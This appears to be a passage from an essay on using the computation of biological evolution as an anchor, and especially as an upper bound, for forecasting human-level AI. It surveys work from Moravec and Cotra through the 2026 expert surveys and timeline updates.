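Moravec made nearly the opposite assumption, that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that in 1988 he predicted human-level AI in 2010, and that in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who used the same method in about 2000, each predicted the late 2020s. All three started from the number of operations a human brain performs each second and worked out when computers would match it. The result would be the same if the brain had not evolved. At most, evolution could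 be evidence that suitable programs aren't too hard to find, which would support the assumption about software.

### Turning cost into years

Another way to get a date is to estimate when someone will have enough computing power to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom reported that commodity computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful, which is a doubling roughly every two years. They estimated that rerunning evolution in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which is 15 to 28 orders of magnitude more than the K computer's 10^16. At that rate of growth, closing the gap would take about 100 to 190 years from 2012. If the bottom of the range should be 10^34, as their inputs imply, it would take at least 120 years.

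With the very simple model of a neuron, computers would be fast enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution in about 2153. Each tenfold reduction in computation from a cleverer search would bring that date forward by 6.7 years. Reductions of 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude would move it to 2119, 2086 or 1985, a range too wide to plan around.

The growth of AI training runs gives a much earlier date. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP is about 200 trillion times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would close that gap in about 20 years and reach the anchor in about 2045. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses a lower figure from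 Epoch, 3.6 times a year. At that rate the gap would take about 26 years to close.

At Shulman and Bostrom's rate, closing the same gap would take 96 years. They counted only improvements in computers, but AI companies have also bought far more computers and run them for longer.

That can't continue for 20 years. If computers go on improving tenfold every 6.7 years, each dollar will buy about 1,000 times as much computation by 2045. Companies would have to achieve the remaining increase, a factor of about 200 billion, mostly by spending more. Even if training Grok 4 had cost only a million dollars, which is far too low, the run in 2045 would cost $200 quadrillion, more than a thousand years of the world's present output.

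Training runs would also run out of electricity. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, a computer as efficient as a brain would use 2 × 10^27 joules to perform 10^41 FLOP, which is as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in 500 years. Unless computers become enormously more efficient than brains, growth in training runs has to slow down long before it reaches the anchor.

Better algorithms, however, would make the date earlier. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain, Cotra's report estimates the computation needed with the methods of 2020. According to the Epoch figures that Alexander uses, algorithms have since become about three times as efficient each year, so Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 240 times as much computation with 2020 methods. If hardware and algorithms both kept improving at these rates, companies would reach the equivalent of 10^41 FLOP in about 2037.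 This date assumes that the improvements apply to whatever method is supposed to need 10^41 FLOP. They plausibly would if that method were training a neural network, but they would do little to reduce the computation needed to simulate an ocean full of worms.

These years are guesses at when a particular amount of computation might become available, not forecasts of human-level AI. Human-level AI could need far less computation and arrive much sooner, or evolution could have been lucky, in which case even 10^41 FLOP might not be enough.

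### What an upper bound does to a forecast

The anchor is more useful as an upper bound. A forecaster who can't say how much computation human-level AI needs may still be able to rule out the largest amounts.

Suppose a forecaster has little idea how much computation the best method of building human-level AI needs, and spreads her belief evenly over the 36 factors of ten from 10^24 to 10^60 FLOP. Each gets a probability of 1/36, or 2.8%. She then becomes certain that the best method needs no more than 10^41 FLOP. The probability of each of the 19 factors of ten above that bound drops to zero, and the probability of each of the 17 below it rises to 1/17, or 5.9%, which is about 2.1 times what it was.

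But if she thinks there's a 30% chance that evolution was lucky and no bound holds, she should take a weighted average of the two cases. The factor becomes 0.7 × 36/17 + 0.3 × 1, or about 1.8.

| Computation needed | No bound | Firm bound at 10^41 | 30% chance of no bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^30 FLOP | 17% | 35% | 30% |
| 10^30 to 10^41 FLOP | 31% | 65% | 54% |
| 10^41 to 10^60 FLOP | 53% | 0% | 16% |

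This is a substantial change, and a fair amount of doubt about how lucky evolution was would not eliminate it. If she had kept the same original range but put the bound at 10^47, to allow for a moderately lucky evolution, the lower ranges would still have become 1.6 times as probable. But the size of the change depends heavily on her original range. If that range had stopped at 10^44, a firm bound at 10^41 would have made the lower ranges only 1.2 times as probable.

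The bound also raises the probability of every range below it by the same factor. If she thought 10^28 and 10^40 FLOP were equally likely before, she should still think so. If training compute grows fivefold each year, training runs would reach 10^28 FLOP about two years after Grok 4 and 10^40 FLOP about 19 years after it, so she has learned nothing about which of those dates is more likely.

### The weight Cotra gave it

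Cotra's report averaged estimates based on six biological quantities, weighting each by how plausible she found it. Sempere notes that the evolution anchor got a weight of only 10%. The combined forecast centred on the 2050s.

According to Alexander, the highest and lowest anchors largely cancel out. If we drop all of them except an estimate based on the human brain and on tasks that take hours to days, Cotra's dates barely change. Evolution therefore did little to determine the dates in the best-known forecast that used it. (Alexander gives the anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41, but this doesn't affect his point.)

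Sempere nevertheless found the evolution anchor "particularly forceful as an 'outside view'", a judgement based on a comparable case rather than a theory of how intelligence works. He believed rerunning evolution would very probably work, so he cared about the anchor more than its weight suggested. He expected his objection about the computation needed to simulate the environment to change a careful forecaster's dates by perhaps 0.1%. The change would be about 10% for someone who relied mainly on Cotra and replaced her whole evolution estimate with much later dates.

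Cotra's report also influenced many other people's views about dates. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a March 2023 survey by Clarke and McCaffary that asked people whom they deferred to on when transformative AI will arrive. The report was the second most common answer, after people's own views.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021. He had disowned that estimate by 2021, when he published an attack on forecasts based on biology. As Alexander summarises it, Yudkowsky didn't trust the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but many people could by 1920, and a graph of engineering budgets wouldn't have shown why. Yudkowsky also thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

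His distrust seems right about evolution, because the number of operations that worms have performed has no obvious connection with the number that a completely different method needs. But an upper bound requires only that rerunning evolution would work, so it would still hold if a new approach to AI needed less computation. As of February 2026, Alexander thought that no such approach had appeared, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did.

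The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model mostly restated Moore's law. The argument was that if computing power grows indefinitely, we will eventually have enough for any method, even one as absurd as simulating 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions and that Cotra's forecast was still useful. The complaint is stronger against the evolutionary argument, because people can easily mistake "computers will eventually be fast enough" for a reason to expect AI soon.

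### What went wrong with the forecast

Alexander concluded that Cotra's biggest mistake was underestimating how quickly algorithms would improve. She and Tom Davidson, who published a revised version of her model in 2023, expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the figure turned out to be about 200%. Together with somewhat faster growth in computation than they expected, this made effective computation grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700.

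Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra used a lower rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broader task than on a single benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have plenty to discover, than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

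In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model, and the median date for human-level AI moved from Davidson's 2043 to 2030. The change came from evidence about how fast the industry was improving, which nobody could have obtained by studying evolution.

### Forecasts in 2026

Published forecasts still differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which respondents estimated when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

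The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave a median of 2047. Without the assumption, the experts' chance of arrival by 2050 falls to about 40% (80% of 50%), and the date with even odds moves to the late 2050s. The chance by 2039 is about 20%, which is not far from Chalmers's view in 2010 that arrival by 2040 would be a surprise.

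The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. Their dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down much, which serves the same purpose as Chalmers's clause about defeaters.

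They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause.

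Lifland and colleagues admit that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of AI speeding up progress this much by November at under 4%. This shows how strong the new evidence was, if METR is right, but also how badly a detailed model can predict the next few months.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as human-level AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare two answers from a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Prediction markets and models based on computation centred on the 2030s. But Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and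 looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Hardly any of this disagreement is about evolution. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both believe that intelligence was not hard to evolve and that 10^41 FLOP would be enough. They differ over whether AI will keep speeding up AI research and how long AI's remaining weaknesses will last.

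The same is true when one person's forecast changes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, both of the AI Futures Project, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting that milestone, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. None of these changes were based on fossils or neuron counts.

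The evolutionary argument mainly affects the 20% chance that the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives to no such AI arriving before 2100. Suppose, generously, that this 20% came entirely from the possibility that AI needs more computation than evolution used, and that AI needing less would certainly arrive by 2100. A firm upper bound on the computation needed would then raise the chance of arrival by 2050 from 40% to 50%. With a 30% chance that evolution was lucky and no bound holds, it would rise to 47%. The true effect must be smaller, because the 20% also has to cover wars, bans, systems that cost too much to run, and a panel that never agrees.
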